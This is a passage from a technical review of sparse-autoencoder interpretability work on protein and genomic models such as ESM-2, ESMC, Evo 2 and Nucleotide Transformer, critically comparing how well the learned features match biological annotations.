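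Even these checks are not fully independent. Claude was given some of the relevant Swiss-Prot annotations when it wrote the descriptions, though excluding the proteins it had been shown did not change any of the verdicts. The labels for helices, strands and coils came from structures that Boltz-1 itself predicted, so a feature can match an error in a predicted structure and still count as correct.

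## What the features recover in protein models

SAEs recover a good deal of known biology even from the smallest ESM-2 model. Simon and Zou found features for catalytic sites, zinc fingers, phosphorylated residues, disordered regions (stretches with no fixed shape), disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines) and the short sequences that send proteins to mitochondria. They trained 20 SAEs per layer without labels, using different learning rates and L1 penalties, then published the one from each layer whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot labels. A typical SAE from the same batch would probably match those labels somewhat less well.

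### Features compared with neurons

In the best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 features match a Swiss-Prot concept. The features cover up to 143 of the 433 concepts. Simon and Zou ran the same test on ESM-2's neurons and found at most 46 matches per layer, covering 15 concepts. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 *Nature Methods* version of the study for a lower figure of 2,309 features, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. The preprint's maximum of 2,548 is 25% of the dictionary, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that under 20% of features have a Swiss-Prot label.

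Simon and Zou call the gap between 46 matching neurons and 2,548 matching features strong evidence of superposition. The ratio is about 55 to 1, but the dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. 25% of features match a concept, compared with 14% of neurons, so a random sample of 320 features from the best layer would contain about 80 matches, which is better than 46 but not dramatically so. The number of concepts matched also depends on the number of candidates, because each concept needs only one good match and 10,240 features offer far more chances than 320 neurons.

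The scoring also puts neurons at a disadvantage. A feature is zero when inactive, so even the lowest threshold separates "on" from "off". A neuron can be positive or negative, and Simon and Zou rescaled each one so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. Its usual value then falls in between, so the five fixed thresholds may not divide its values usefully. The test also misses neurons that signal a concept with a strongly negative value.

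The "neurons" in this comparison are the 320 coordinates of the residual stream. InterPLM did not test the neurons inside each transformer layer's feed-forward block, which are more likely to be individually meaningful because a non-linear function acts on each one separately.

The 55-to-1 ratio mostly reflects the size of the dictionary, but the features are still interesting. The 46 matching neurons cover only 15 concepts, so they are highly redundant, and nobody has found single neurons for most of what the features detect. The matches also depend on what ESM-2 learned, since they vanish when its weights are shuffled.

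### Specific and general features

Many features respond to a narrower pattern than any label describes. For example, three of Simon and Zou's features respond to nearly every glycine, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Three others respond to glycine when it recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen.

Simon and Zou looked for relationships between features by clustering their decoder directions. Features with similar directions change the activation in similar ways. In one cluster, three features respond to the binding site of kinases, near the catalytic loop that helps transfer a phosphate group to another protein. One is active on a helix and a strand just before the loop, while the other two are active on different areas close to it. Each feature reached more than 80% of its maximum on the proteins that most strongly activated the other two, so the three seem to be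 active on different parts of much the same kinases.

The three beta-barrel features, one specific to TonB-dependent receptors and two more general, form another cluster. They differ in which proteins they recognise but have similar directions. Simon and Zou take this as a sign that ESM-2's activation space reflects the natural hierarchy of barrel proteins. They may be right, but two hand-picked clusters of three features can't show how common such hierarchies are. A third cluster contains features for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. No Swiss-Prot concept labels these features, so their shared function is a first clue to what they detect.

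The same study tried to distinguish features that are active on residues close together in the chain from features that are active on residues close together in the folded structure. For each feature, the researchers took up to 100 proteins with AlphaFold structures, found the most active residue in each, and averaged the activity within two positions along the chain and within 6 ångströms in space. They compared both averages with shuffled activity. The two measures overlap because neighbouring residues in a chain are only about 3.8 ångströms apart, so a feature that covers a few residues in a row will also look clustered in space. InterPLM's website colours features by the ratio of the two effects, which helps, but leaving near neighbours in the chain out of the spatial average would separate the effects more cleanly.

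Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found a similar mixture in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which is about 80 times larger. They trained TopK SAEs on a million protein sequences and built a viewer, InterProt, to inspect the features. They found several features for alpha helices rather than one general feature, including features for the beginning of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein, and for helices above a certain length. Setlur and colleagues saw the same kind of division in the four features that share a label for an ATPase domain.

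### Features for protein families

Adams and colleagues found that many features respond strongly to only one protein family. One is active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics, but barely responds to similar helices in other proteins. By contrast, a feature for disordered regions responds across many unrelated families.

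To count such features, the researchers used each one as a detector for a family:

1. They found the protein that activated the feature most strongly and looked up its InterPro family.
2. They predicted that a protein belonged to this family if the feature's activity exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.
3. They scored the best threshold on held-out proteins and called the feature family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7.

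This test is stricter than InterPLM's because the cut-off is higher and the researchers first clustered Swiss-Prot at 30% sequence identity to keep out near-duplicates. However, a feature that responds to three closely related families would probably fail, because the test compares it with only one. InterPro defines its families largely by sequence signatures, so the result shows that ESM-2 groups sequences much as InterPro does, but not that these features track the proteins' functions.

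Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also found family features in ESM-2. They trained SAEs on activations for single residues and on vectors that represent an entire protein. Many of the protein-level features were associated with Gene Ontology terms, from broad to narrow. Claude's descriptions of features at both levels often named a family, such as the NAD kinases, or a function, such as methyltransferase activity. The protein-level result is weaker evidence that ESM-2 has dedicated family features, because a feature of a whole-protein vector has no position in the chain and so can describe little except properties of the whole protein.

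The study also included transcoders. Features from every SAE and transcoder were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons, so this advantage does not depend on the SAE's task of reconstructing an activation.

### Effects of layers and settings

The features an SAE finds depend on the layer. Adams and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 features, with 64 active per residue, on several layers and sorted the features by the typical length of the stretch where they are active. "Point" features mark single residues, "motif" features mark stretches of up to 300 residues, and "whole" features cover more than 80% of the sequence. A separate category contains features that recur at regular intervals. Family-specific features were most common in the early-to-middle layers and declined later. Features also tended to mark longer stretches in earlier layers than in later ones. The researchers suggest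 that later layers specialise in producing the final prediction. This fits ESM-2's training task, which requires a separate prediction for each hidden residue.

The paper also trains linear probes to see what information each layer holds. A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of feature strengths, so the features with the largest weights are good ones to inspect. In layer 4, the top feature for predicting helices gives only an indirect clue, since it responds to proline, an amino acid that tends to disrupt helices and often sits at their ends. By layer 16, the top features respond to the helices themselves and are active almost nowhere else.

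Layer 28 contains a feature for a signal that directs proteins to the cell nucleus. The signal is two clusters of the positively charged amino acids arginine and lysine, separated by a linker of about 10 to 12 residues. The feature is active on both clusters even when the linker's length varies, so it detects more than a fixed string of amino acids. Another feature marks the place where the cell cuts off a signal peptide, a short sequence at the start of many proteins bound for the outside of the cell.

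However, a feature can predict a label without detecting the mechanism behind it. One feature among the best predictors of a location outside the cell responds only to cuticle proteins, which help form insect exoskeletons. It predicts the location because these proteins end up outside the cell, but it detects the protein family rather than the signal that sends them there. One of the predictors for cell membranes responds mainly to runs of alanine, and its biological role is unclear.

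In layer 24, allowing fewer active features per residue or enlarging the dictionary produced more family-specific features. The mix of short and long features stayed roughly the same as the dictionary grew. Adams and colleagues suggest that family-specific features carry the most important signals, so they remain when the SAE can use only a few features.

Alternatively, the SAE may be combining properties that ESM-2 represents separately. Members of a family share many properties, including a fold, a binding site and often a location in the cell. An SAE limited to a few active features can use one feature for the whole combination, just as the fourth direction in the two-dimensional example replaced two concepts that often occurred together. Both explanations predict more family-specific features at lower k, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The number of such features depends at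 least partly on the researcher's settings, so it isn't a count of the families ESM-2 represents.

### Scaling to 3 billion parameters

A larger model should capture more biology, and its SAE features do match more of it. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on layers 18 and 36 of the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, using 10 million protein sequences (2.5 billion residues). They also tried Matryoshka SAEs because proteins are organised at several scales, from short patterns of amino acids to large assemblies.

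For the comparison with the 8-million-parameter model, every dictionary had 20,480 features and k = 100. The researchers used InterPLM's domain-adjusted F1, its cut-off of 0.5, and a list of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts.

| Concepts with a matching feature | 8M, TopK | 8M, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK | 3B, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 476 | 95 | 72 | 233 | 233 |
| Domains (256) | 72 | 50 | 195 | 193 |
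| Regions (55) | 13 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Motifs (37) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Zinc fingers (15) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The larger model roughly doubles or triples the number of concepts matched, but most of the gain is in domains. With TopK, they account for 123 of the 138 additional concepts. The adjusted F1 is also most lenient for domains. Matching short motifs requires more precision, and even the 3B model has features for only five or six of 37.

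Part of the gap probably comes from the SAEs, which keep 100 features active for both models. That is hardly sparse for the small model, which has 320 dimensions, but much sparser relative to the 3B model's 2,560. Simon and Zou's SAEs matched 143 of 433 concepts (33%) in the same 8M model, compared with 20% for the better of Parsan and colleagues' two. The comparison is rough because the concept lists differ somewhat, but if 33% is a fairer figure for the small model, the larger model's 49% is about one and a half times as high, rather than two and a half.

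The Matryoshka design made little difference to these counts. It matched the same number of concepts as TopK in the 3B model and fewer in the 8M model. It may still have advantages, because it is meant to arrange features from general to specific, which a count of matching concepts doesn't measure. Parsan and colleagues did not report how the number or size of the nested groups affects the results.

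### What survives reconstruction

An SAE's features can explain a model's behaviour only if the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses. The 3B model allows a direct test because ESMFold uses that model's activations to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure. If the reconstruction loses important information, the predicted structures should get worse.

ESMFold normally uses activations from every layer, so replacing one layer's activations would reveal little because the others could compensate. Parsan and colleagues therefore removed the activations from all layers except the last, layer 36, and replaced that layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. They compared the predictions with experimental structures by RMSD, which is roughly the typical distance between matching backbone atoms after the two structures are aligned.

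| What ESMFold received from ESM-2 | Average RMSD from experiment |
|---|---|
| Activations from all layers | 3.1 Å |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 Å |
| The SAE's reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 Å |
| Nothing | 15.1 Å |

The reconstruction keeps about 98% of the improvement gained by using layer 36 (11.9 of 12.2 ångströms). Even SAEs with 8 to 32 active features per residue recovered much of ESMFold's accuracy.

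The test covered only 17 proteins from CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in blind structure prediction, and the researchers had filtered these partly by how well ESMFold predicted their structures. Structures predicted from the reconstruction differed from those predicted from the original layer 36 by 3.1 ångströms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Distances can't be negative, so a spread that large suggests most structures changed little and a few changed a great deal.

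Predicting amino acids seems to need more active features than predicting structure. Replacing layer 18's activations in ESM-2 with reconstructions that used fewer than 10 active features raised its cross-entropy loss by about 2.5 to 3.0. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the model can have kept very little of its predictive ability. The increase approached zero for TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with more than 100 active features, and L1 SAEs did worse. This result is not directly comparable with the one for ESMFold, because errors at layer 18 pass through another 18 layers before reaching the output.

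Parsan and colleagues also checked whether the reconstruction preserves ESM-2's information about which residues evolve together. They changed each residue in turn and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at every other position. Pairs that strongly influence each other tend to touch in the folded protein. Contacts predicted this way were about as accurate with the reconstruction as with the original activations, in both the 8M and 3B models.

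These tests show that the dictionaries retain most of the information that matters for structure, but not that the individual features are meaningful. Rotating the axes of the activation space, for example, would preserve all the information without making any axis easier to interpret.

### ESMC and descriptions for every feature

The largest ESMC model is twice as large as the model Parsan and colleagues used, and Biohub's SAE for it comes with a description of every feature. GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions and assigned all 16,384 features to 14 categories, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), which uses the layer-60 features to predict what enzymes do.

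| Category | Features | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Structural motifs | 3,096 | 18.9% |
| Ligand-binding sites | 2,984 | 18.2% |
| Domains | 2,254 | 13.8% |
| Membrane association | 1,938 | 11.8% |
| Disorder | 1,431 | 8.7% |
| Catalytic function | 1,189 | 7.3% |
| Interaction sites | 1,003 | 6.1% |
| Compositional bias | 967 | 5.9% |
| Post-translational modifications | 698 | 4.3% |
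| Repeats | 284 | 1.7% |
| Sequence motifs | 269 | 1.6% |
| Other categories | 271 | 1.7% |

A stretch of a protein has compositional bias if it contains unusually many of certain amino acids. Post-translational modifications are chemical changes the cell makes to a protein after building it.

This complete coverage and InterPLM's 25% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the larger model is more interpretable. InterPLM's features had to reach a minimum score against a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model prompted to describe a feature will nearly always produce a description, whether or not the feature is coherent. Most of the Boltz-1 features that Jedryszek and Crook tested failed the intruder test, and even some that passed had inaccurate descriptions. The category counts are best read as tallies of GPT-5's proposed descriptions. They are plausible in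 outline, since binding sites, domains and membrane segments are also prominent in Swiss-Prot, but GPT-5's description of 2,984 features as ligand-binding does not confirm that they correspond to binding sites.

Descriptions of this kind are useful mainly for proteins that databases have little or no information about. Biohub's atlas covers 6.8 billion proteins, about 12,000 for every entry in Swiss-Prot. For most of them, a feature that also occurs in better-known proteins may be one of the few clues to function. An error in that feature's description would spread to every protein in which the feature is active.

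### Annotations in training and features for pairs

The SAEs described so far learned without labels. Ordinary SAEs like these may spread a concept over many features or mix several concepts in one. *ProtSAE* (2025) addresses this by training with annotations that record which concepts apply to which proteins. It steers chosen features towards those concepts, to make each one match a single defined concept, and uses forced activations and feature rescaling to keep the reconstruction accurate.

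Because ProtSAE is trained to find concepts that researchers have chosen, a match between its features and the annotations is only weak evidence of how the protein model organises information. Finding a zinc-finger feature with an ordinary SAE is more informative, because the SAE could have failed to find one. If a ProtSAE feature works on unfamiliar proteins, the model's activations must contain information about the concept, but a linear probe can show that too. ProtSAE is therefore better suited to building a convenient set of detectors than to discovering what a model has learned by itself.

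*PairSAE* (2026) instead changes the input by applying SAEs to co-folding models, which predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. These models have a vector for every pair of residues as well as one for each residue, so a protein with 300 residues has 90,000 pair vectors. A feature of a pair vector can represent a relationship, such as contact between two distant parts of the chain. An SAE on single-residue vectors could mark both ends of the contact but couldn't directly indicate that they touch each other.

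Pair features also need different ground truth. Most Swiss-Prot labels apply to single residues or stretches, although disulfide annotations name both cysteines. Solved structures are a richer source because they give the distance between every pair of residues. A fair test must compare pairs at the same separation along the chain, since residues close in the sequence are nearly always close in space.

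### Findings that recur across models

Features for zinc sites have appeared in the widest range of models. Simon and Zou found them in ESM-2 8M, and *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes zinc-finger features from a separately trained SAE on the same model. ESM-2 3B has features for five of the 15 zinc-finger concepts, and Jedryszek and Crook found zinc-binding features in Boltz-1. Boltz-1 is the most informative case because it was trained to predict structures rather than hidden amino acids. Features for disulfide bonds also appear in the 8M and 650M versions of ESM-2, and *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports them in a model adapted to nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments.

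Both examples involve cysteine, which is rare in most proteins and highly conserved where it forms a bond or holds a metal ion. The sequence patterns at these sites are unusually clear, so they are among the easiest for a model to learn and for an SAE to isolate. Their recurrence is good evidence that SAEs can reliably find strong sequence patterns, but weaker evidence that they can find subtler properties, such as the short motifs that even the 3B model mostly missed.

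Family-specific features and the division of broad concepts into narrower ones also appear in several SAEs, trained on different sizes of ESM-2 with different ways of enforcing sparsity. These results are not fully independent, because all sizes of ESM-2 learned from the same kind of data with the same objective. Two groups found evidence that features have an advantage over neurons, again only in ESM-2.

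Other findings each rest on a single study. Adams and colleagues reported the changes from early to late layers and the effect of k on family-specific features, both in the 650M model. The evidence that structure prediction survives reconstruction comes from one SAE design family, one structure predictor and 17 proteins. The evidence for the benefit of scale comes from two model sizes, with SAEs that were not equally sparse relative to their inputs. Parsan and colleagues note that testing intermediate sizes might show the gains levelling off.

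## What the features recover in genomic models

SAEs on genomic models have recovered genes, exons and other clearly marked elements more convincingly than the sequences that control when genes are active. This is partly because DNA is harder to label than protein. Each position has only four possible letters, so short patterns recur by chance. In random sequence, a given string of six nucleotides appears about once every 4,096 bases, or some 700,000 times in a genome as long as the human one. Many sites where proteins bind DNA are only a little longer than six nucleotides.

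Less than 2% of the human genome encodes protein, and much of the rest has no known function, so a feature active there may not match any label. Where labels exist, they often overlap. One base can lie in a gene, in an exon, and in a codon (three nucleotides that specify an amino acid) that encodes part of a helix, while a second gene runs along the opposite strand. Labeling features is also difficult because an element that controls a gene can lie hundreds of thousands of bases away from it.

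*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explains why these regulatory elements are especially hard to learn from sequence alone. Evolution preserves an element's function more than its exact sequence, so many different sequences can have the same effect. One sequence can also act differently in different cell types. A model trained to predict nucleotides therefore mostly learns to predict background sequence. According to the review, such models often represent human regulatory DNA less well than models trained directly on laboratory measurements.

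### The Evo 2 dictionary

Brixi and colleagues trained their main SAE on a billion Evo 2 activations, half from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and half from eukaryotes. The prokaryotic half came from 2,752 genomes. The eukaryotic half came only from gene-rich regions in 16 species, so the dictionary had little chance to learn features for elements far from any gene. The activations came from layer 26 of 32, which Goodfire picked after a first look at several layers. That is relatively late compared with the layers Goodfire had studied in language models. Goodfire suggests that a model with so few tokens to choose between needs fewer layers at the end to turn the patterns it finds into a prediction.

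To find a feature for a known element, the researchers compared each feature's activity in sequences with and without that element and inspected those with the largest difference. For exons and introns (the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA), they ranked features on 50 stretches of human chromosome 1 by

score = Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3),

where fᵢ is the feature's strength at base i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the element and 0 outside it. Activity inside the element counts once in the feature's favour, and activity outside counts three times against it. A positive score therefore requires more than three quarters of the feature's total activity to fall inside.

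| Feature | Where it is active | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| f/15680 | Coding sequence | Precision, recall and F1 on 1,000 human genes |
| f/28339 | Introns | Same |
| f/1050 | Start of an exon | Same, counting the first 25 bases as correct |
| f/25666 | Last base of an exon | Same, counting only that base as correct |
| f/28741, f/22326 | DNA encoding helices and sheets | Correlation with AlphaFold structures of *E. coli* proteins |
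| f/24278 | After a damaging mutation in a gene | Precision, recall and F1 on 500 mutated sequences |
| f/19746 | Prophages | Activity in viral and bacterial stretches of 100 genomes |

The scores for the two boundary features are not equally strong evidence, and the score for f/1050 is the weaker one. The researchers settled on 25 bases for exon starts after seeing where f/1050 was active, so its score partly reflects a label fitted to the feature. The label for f/25666 is much stricter because it covers a single base. Evo 2 has not yet received any of the intron at that base, so the feature can mark the boundary only if the model predicts it. That is plausible for a model trained to predict the next nucleotide.

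All 1,000 test genes had at least five exons, and the test left out the DNA between genes. This affects precision, which depends on how common the label is. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of coding bases and 1% of all others. If coding bases make up 5% of the sequence, its precision is 0.83. If they make up 1.5%, which is closer to their share of the whole human genome, its precision falls to 0.58. A biologist therefore can't use a score measured only inside genes to judge how well the feature would find genes in an unannotated genome.

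The coding feature is also active on bacterial genes, which is good evidence that it detects something general, since bacterial and human genes are organised very differently. A test on the woolly mammoth is less informative. Brixi and colleagues found that the exon and intron features matched the structure of one mammoth gene, PDK3, and took this as evidence that the features generalise, because Evo 2's training data contained no mammoth DNA. But the training data did contain the nearly identical African elephant genome, and the researchers had derived the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's.

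For protein structure, the researchers selected the features whose activity along *E. coli* genes correlated best with helices and sheets in the encoded proteins. Evo 2 receives only nucleotides, so these features suggest that it also represents something about the protein. However, codons alone could explain some of the correlation, because some amino acids, such as alanine and leucine, are especially common in helices. A comparison with a simple predictor that uses only codons would show how much more the features capture.

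The mutation experiment has a better control because it compares sequences that are identical except for the mutation, so neither the gene's location nor its general composition can explain a difference in feature activity. Deleting one base from a gene causes a frameshift, which changes how every later codon is read and usually ruins the protein. The researchers mutated human genes and, using a second SAE trained only on eukaryotic DNA, looked for features that became more active after both frameshifts and premature stop signals but not after single-letter substitutions. Three features qualified, and the researchers studied f/24278. However, the scoring was lenient because any activity within 100 bases after the mutation counted as a detection.

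Other features respond to short patterns in promoters, the stretches just before genes where transcription begins. The researchers collected the sequence around each feature's active positions in 1,000 human promoters, derived a consensus pattern, and compared it with the known binding motifs of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Several patterns matched closely, but the researchers chose the examples by hand, so the matches do not show how many motifs the dictionary covers. A matching pattern also does not mean that a protein binds there.

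The Evo 2 preprint's abstract says that the model "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". The abstract of the journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), instead describes "representations associated with biological features". The later wording fits the evidence better because most of these checks measure correlations.

### The prophage feature and the CRISPR test

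A prophage is the genome of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, after it has inserted itself into a bacterial chromosome. To find feature f/19746, Brixi and colleagues marked prophages in 100 prokaryotic genomes with geNomad, a program that detects viral sequence, and selected the feature whose activity differed most between the prophages and the DNA around them. In *E. coli*, the feature is active on prophages from an independent reference annotation, including a degraded prophage called CPZ-55.

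The feature is also active in a CRISPR array, the part of a bacterial genome that stores short pieces of DNA from past infections. These pieces, called spacers, sit between copies of a repeated sequence. Many spacers come from phages, so the feature might respond to viral DNA, or it might respond to the layout of the array, whatever the spacers contain. The researchers altered one *E. coli* array to test which explanation was right.

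| Change to the array | Effect on the feature's activity |
|---|---|
| Scramble every spacer | None |
| Replace all repeats with one scrambled sequence | Lost on the first two spacers only |
| Replace each repeat with a different scrambled sequence | Usual pattern lost |

Scrambling the spacers did not silence the feature, so in this array it evidently responds to the layout rather than to viral sequence in the spacers. The second change, scrambling the repeat, supports the same reading. The scrambled repeat is new to Evo 2, but after a few copies the model can detect the repetition from context, and the activity returns. The feature is also active after the last repeat, where no spacer follows, because Evo 2 processes DNA in one direction and cannot yet detect that the array has ended.

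Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages rather than just memorising phage sequences. The experiment rules out memorised spacers as the cause of the feature's activity in this array. But the only evidence for the association with phages is that the same feature is active in both the array and prophages. The SAE could instead have merged two separate patterns into one feature, or the feature could represent foreign DNA in general. The researchers altered only the array, so the experiment also does not show what the feature responds to in prophages.

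The SAE is public, under the name *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so others could test the feature independently. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran it on 80 bacterial genomes in which experts had marked 386 prophages. They scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TN counts true negatives. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Unlike F1, the MCC also takes true negatives into account.

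| Method | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

A single feature from an SAE trained without labels comes close to a classifier that could use the whole activation. Some of the feature's performance comes from later processing, in which Brixi and colleagues smoothed the signal, merged nearby regions and removed short ones. The same steps raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. geNomad did better still, which is unsurprising because it also compares sequences with known viral genes, and because Brixi and colleagues had used geNomad's labels to choose the feature.

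Results for individual genomes varied widely around the average. In some, f/19746 was active almost only in prophages, while in others it was noisy or active mainly elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have had too little training data for some groups of bacteria, or that it spreads the prophage signal over several features. Whatever the cause, showing only a few hand-picked genomes would misrepresent how well the feature works.

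Incomplete labels also affect the scores. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two of their models had flagged but the experts had not. They judged 22 to be likely phages, so some apparent errors were probably correct. They put 191 in weaker categories, including other mobile DNA that shares genes with phages. Brixi and colleagues had seen f/19746 activate in regions that geNomad did not mark as viral but that contained integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a chromosome. Such regions could be missed prophages, but other mobile elements carry integrases too.

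### A benchmark of human annotations

Hand-picked features show what an SAE can find, but not how often it succeeds. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) measures this with 55 evaluations based on human genome annotations. SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of them (76%), and the F1 score was above 0.7 in 26 of those 42.

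The 26 high scores are the most informative part of this result. An F1 above 0.7 requires precision and recall of at least 0.54 each, which is much stricter than InterPLM's cut-off. The 42 wins over single neurons are harder to interpret, because Brixi and colleagues' dictionary has eight features for every neuron and so offers more candidates. Even if a feature were no more likely than a neuron to match a concept well, the best match would be a feature in eight cases out of nine, or about 49 of 55. Many features resemble one another, so the advantage from having more candidates is smaller than this, but the 42 wins would not by themselves show that the typical feature is better than the typical neuron.

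The features did not perform best in 13 evaluations, for at least three plausible reasons. The SAE may have split a broad concept, such as enhancers (elements that increase a gene's activity), into many narrow features, each precise but with low recall. It may have discarded a weak signal, since it rebuilds each activation from only a few features. Or the concept may be a matter of degree, such as the proportion of G and C in a region. A sparse feature suits such a concept poorly because the concept has some value at every base.

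A follow-up experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations by training a classifier on several features together. The classifier should recover the concept if splitting is the problem, but if the SAE has lost the signal, no combination of features will do as well as the raw activation.

Features from intermediate layers did best in the benchmark. Goodfire's late layer may therefore be a poor choice for some human annotations, even if it suits the elements that Brixi and colleagues examined. Adding other species to the SAE's training data improved the recovery of human features, possibly because functional elements stay similar across species while the surrounding sequence changes, so a feature for such an element is useful in more of the data. Training on longer stretches of DNA also helped, perhaps because an SAE trained on short ones never receives activations that reflect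 distant context.

The study also built an atlas that groups related features in a graph. This organised genomic concepts better than grouping features by comparing the SAE's weights, which is essentially what Simon and Zou did with their protein features.

### Nucleotide Transformer and the viral enhancer

*Decode-gLM* (2025) reports SAEs for several layers and sizes of Nucleotide Transformer. Together, their features matched more than 100 kinds of functional annotation. One match was to the enhancer of cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common human virus. This was unexpected because Nucleotide Transformer's training data was not supposed to contain any viral genomes.

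The match could have arisen without any viral DNA in the training data. CMV relies on human proteins to activate its genes, so its enhancer contains binding sites that also occur in human DNA. A model could have learned these sites from animal genomes and responded to their combination. The researchers therefore traced the signal to its source and found that sequences labelled as non-viral in the reference databases had carried viral DNA into the training set.

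Laboratory contamination is a likely route. Molecular biologists routinely put the CMV enhancer into plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells, because it drives strong expression in many cell types. Plasmid fragments are a well-known contaminant of genome assemblies, where they are mislabeled as DNA from the organism being sequenced.

The SAE was not strictly necessary, since a direct search of the training data for viral sequences would have found the same fragments. But that search requires knowing which sequences to look for, and the feature indicated which one was worth checking. The case also shows that excluding data by its label can miss some of what should be excluded. Eukaryotic viruses could have entered Evo 2's training data in a similar way despite being excluded, although the model's poor performance on them suggests that any leak had little effect.

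*Decode-gLM* also introduces Meta-SAEs to genomic models. A Meta-SAE reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE. If several features share part of their direction, the Meta-SAE can represent that part with a single, more general feature. One such feature covers several HIV annotations. HIV is a virus, and laboratories use parts of its genome to deliver genes, so it is again unclear how the sequence got into the training data.

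*Hidden State Genomics* (May 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about labels. Its SAEs cover all 24 layers of the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer v2. The researchers labelled features by correlating them with reference tracks of regulatory activity along the genome, but the labels were inconsistent from layer to layer.

The two results are compatible because a count across many layers and model sizes includes an annotation if it has just one good match, so the count can be high even when most layers have no match. The labels also differ. A viral enhancer has a nearly fixed sequence, while a regulatory track records activity in particular cells, and the model receives no information about the cell.

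The researchers then built two graphs linking DNA sequences to the features active on them, one for sequences that bind the cancer drug cisplatin and one for sequences that do not. They ranked the features by PageRank, which gives a high score to nodes connected to other high-scoring nodes, and looked for features that were central in only one graph. They conclude that Nucleotide Transformer encodes detailed local patterns and conservation more than complex regulatory logic. That agrees with Nagai and colleagues' account, but the choice of cisplatin favours this outcome. The drug binds mainly where two guanines (G) are adjacent, so one would expect to find mostly local patterns.

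### Smaller models and models trained on measurements

Even a small model has features for short patterns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of HyenaDNA-small-32k, which was trained only on the human reference genome. One feature, f/357, is active on cytosines. This is a useful check that the SAE works, but it reveals little about biology because the input already identifies each nucleotide.

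Other features matched transcription factor binding sites on chromosome 14, with fairly high precision and variable recall. The labels came from the genome-wide sites in JASPAR, a database of binding motifs. They mark places where the sequence fits a motif, even though a protein may never bind there. As with InterPro's labels for proteins, a good score shows only that the feature detects the sequence pattern.

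Models trained on laboratory measurements can learn regulation more directly. Borzoi, for example, predicts gene expression and the chemical and physical state of DNA from the DNA sequence. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* describes TopK SAEs trained on Borzoi's early convolutional layers. Their features correspond to motifs for proteins that bind DNA or RNA and to transposable elements, which are sequences that can copy or move themselves around the genome. The researchers mapped hundreds of significant patterns to known transcription-factor binding sites. Early convolutional layers combine only nearby bases, so one would expect to find motifs there.

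Later layers may contain more information about cell type. In models of chromatin, the packaged form of DNA, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* reports 57 features specific to a cellular context in an early layer and 215 in a late one. Some relate to the transcription factors that define a cell's lineage. Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer cannot get this kind of information from the DNA sequence alone.

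### Thresholds and baselines

The genomic studies use such different tests that their scores cannot be ranked against one another.

| Study | How it measures a match | What it compares the features with |
|---|---|---|
| Brixi and colleagues (exons and introns) | F1, counting any non-zero activity | Activity on other kinds of sequence |
| Lindsey and colleagues | MCC after smoothing and tuning | A classifier on Evo 2 and conventional tools |
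| *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* | F1 | Raw Evo 2 activations |
| *Decode-gLM* | Matches with functional annotations | A randomly initialised model |
| *Hidden State Genomics* | Correlation with regulatory tracks | The same test in other layers |
| Guan and colleagues | F1, counting activity above 0.15 | No baseline |

Counting a feature as active wherever it is non-zero leaves no threshold to tune, but a feature that is strong on exons and weakly active elsewhere will have low precision. Guan and colleagues exclude weak activity with a cut-off of 0.15, but they describe no rescaling, so the same cut-off could exclude most of one feature's activity and almost none of another's. InterPLM rescales activity and uses multiple thresholds, which accounts better for differences between features.

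The choice of baseline matters even more, because comparing exons with introns shows that a feature is selective, but not that it is more selective than a neuron. Only the ICML study and Lindsey and colleagues compare features with another way of reading the same model. Comparison with a randomly initialised model instead tests whether a match depends on training.

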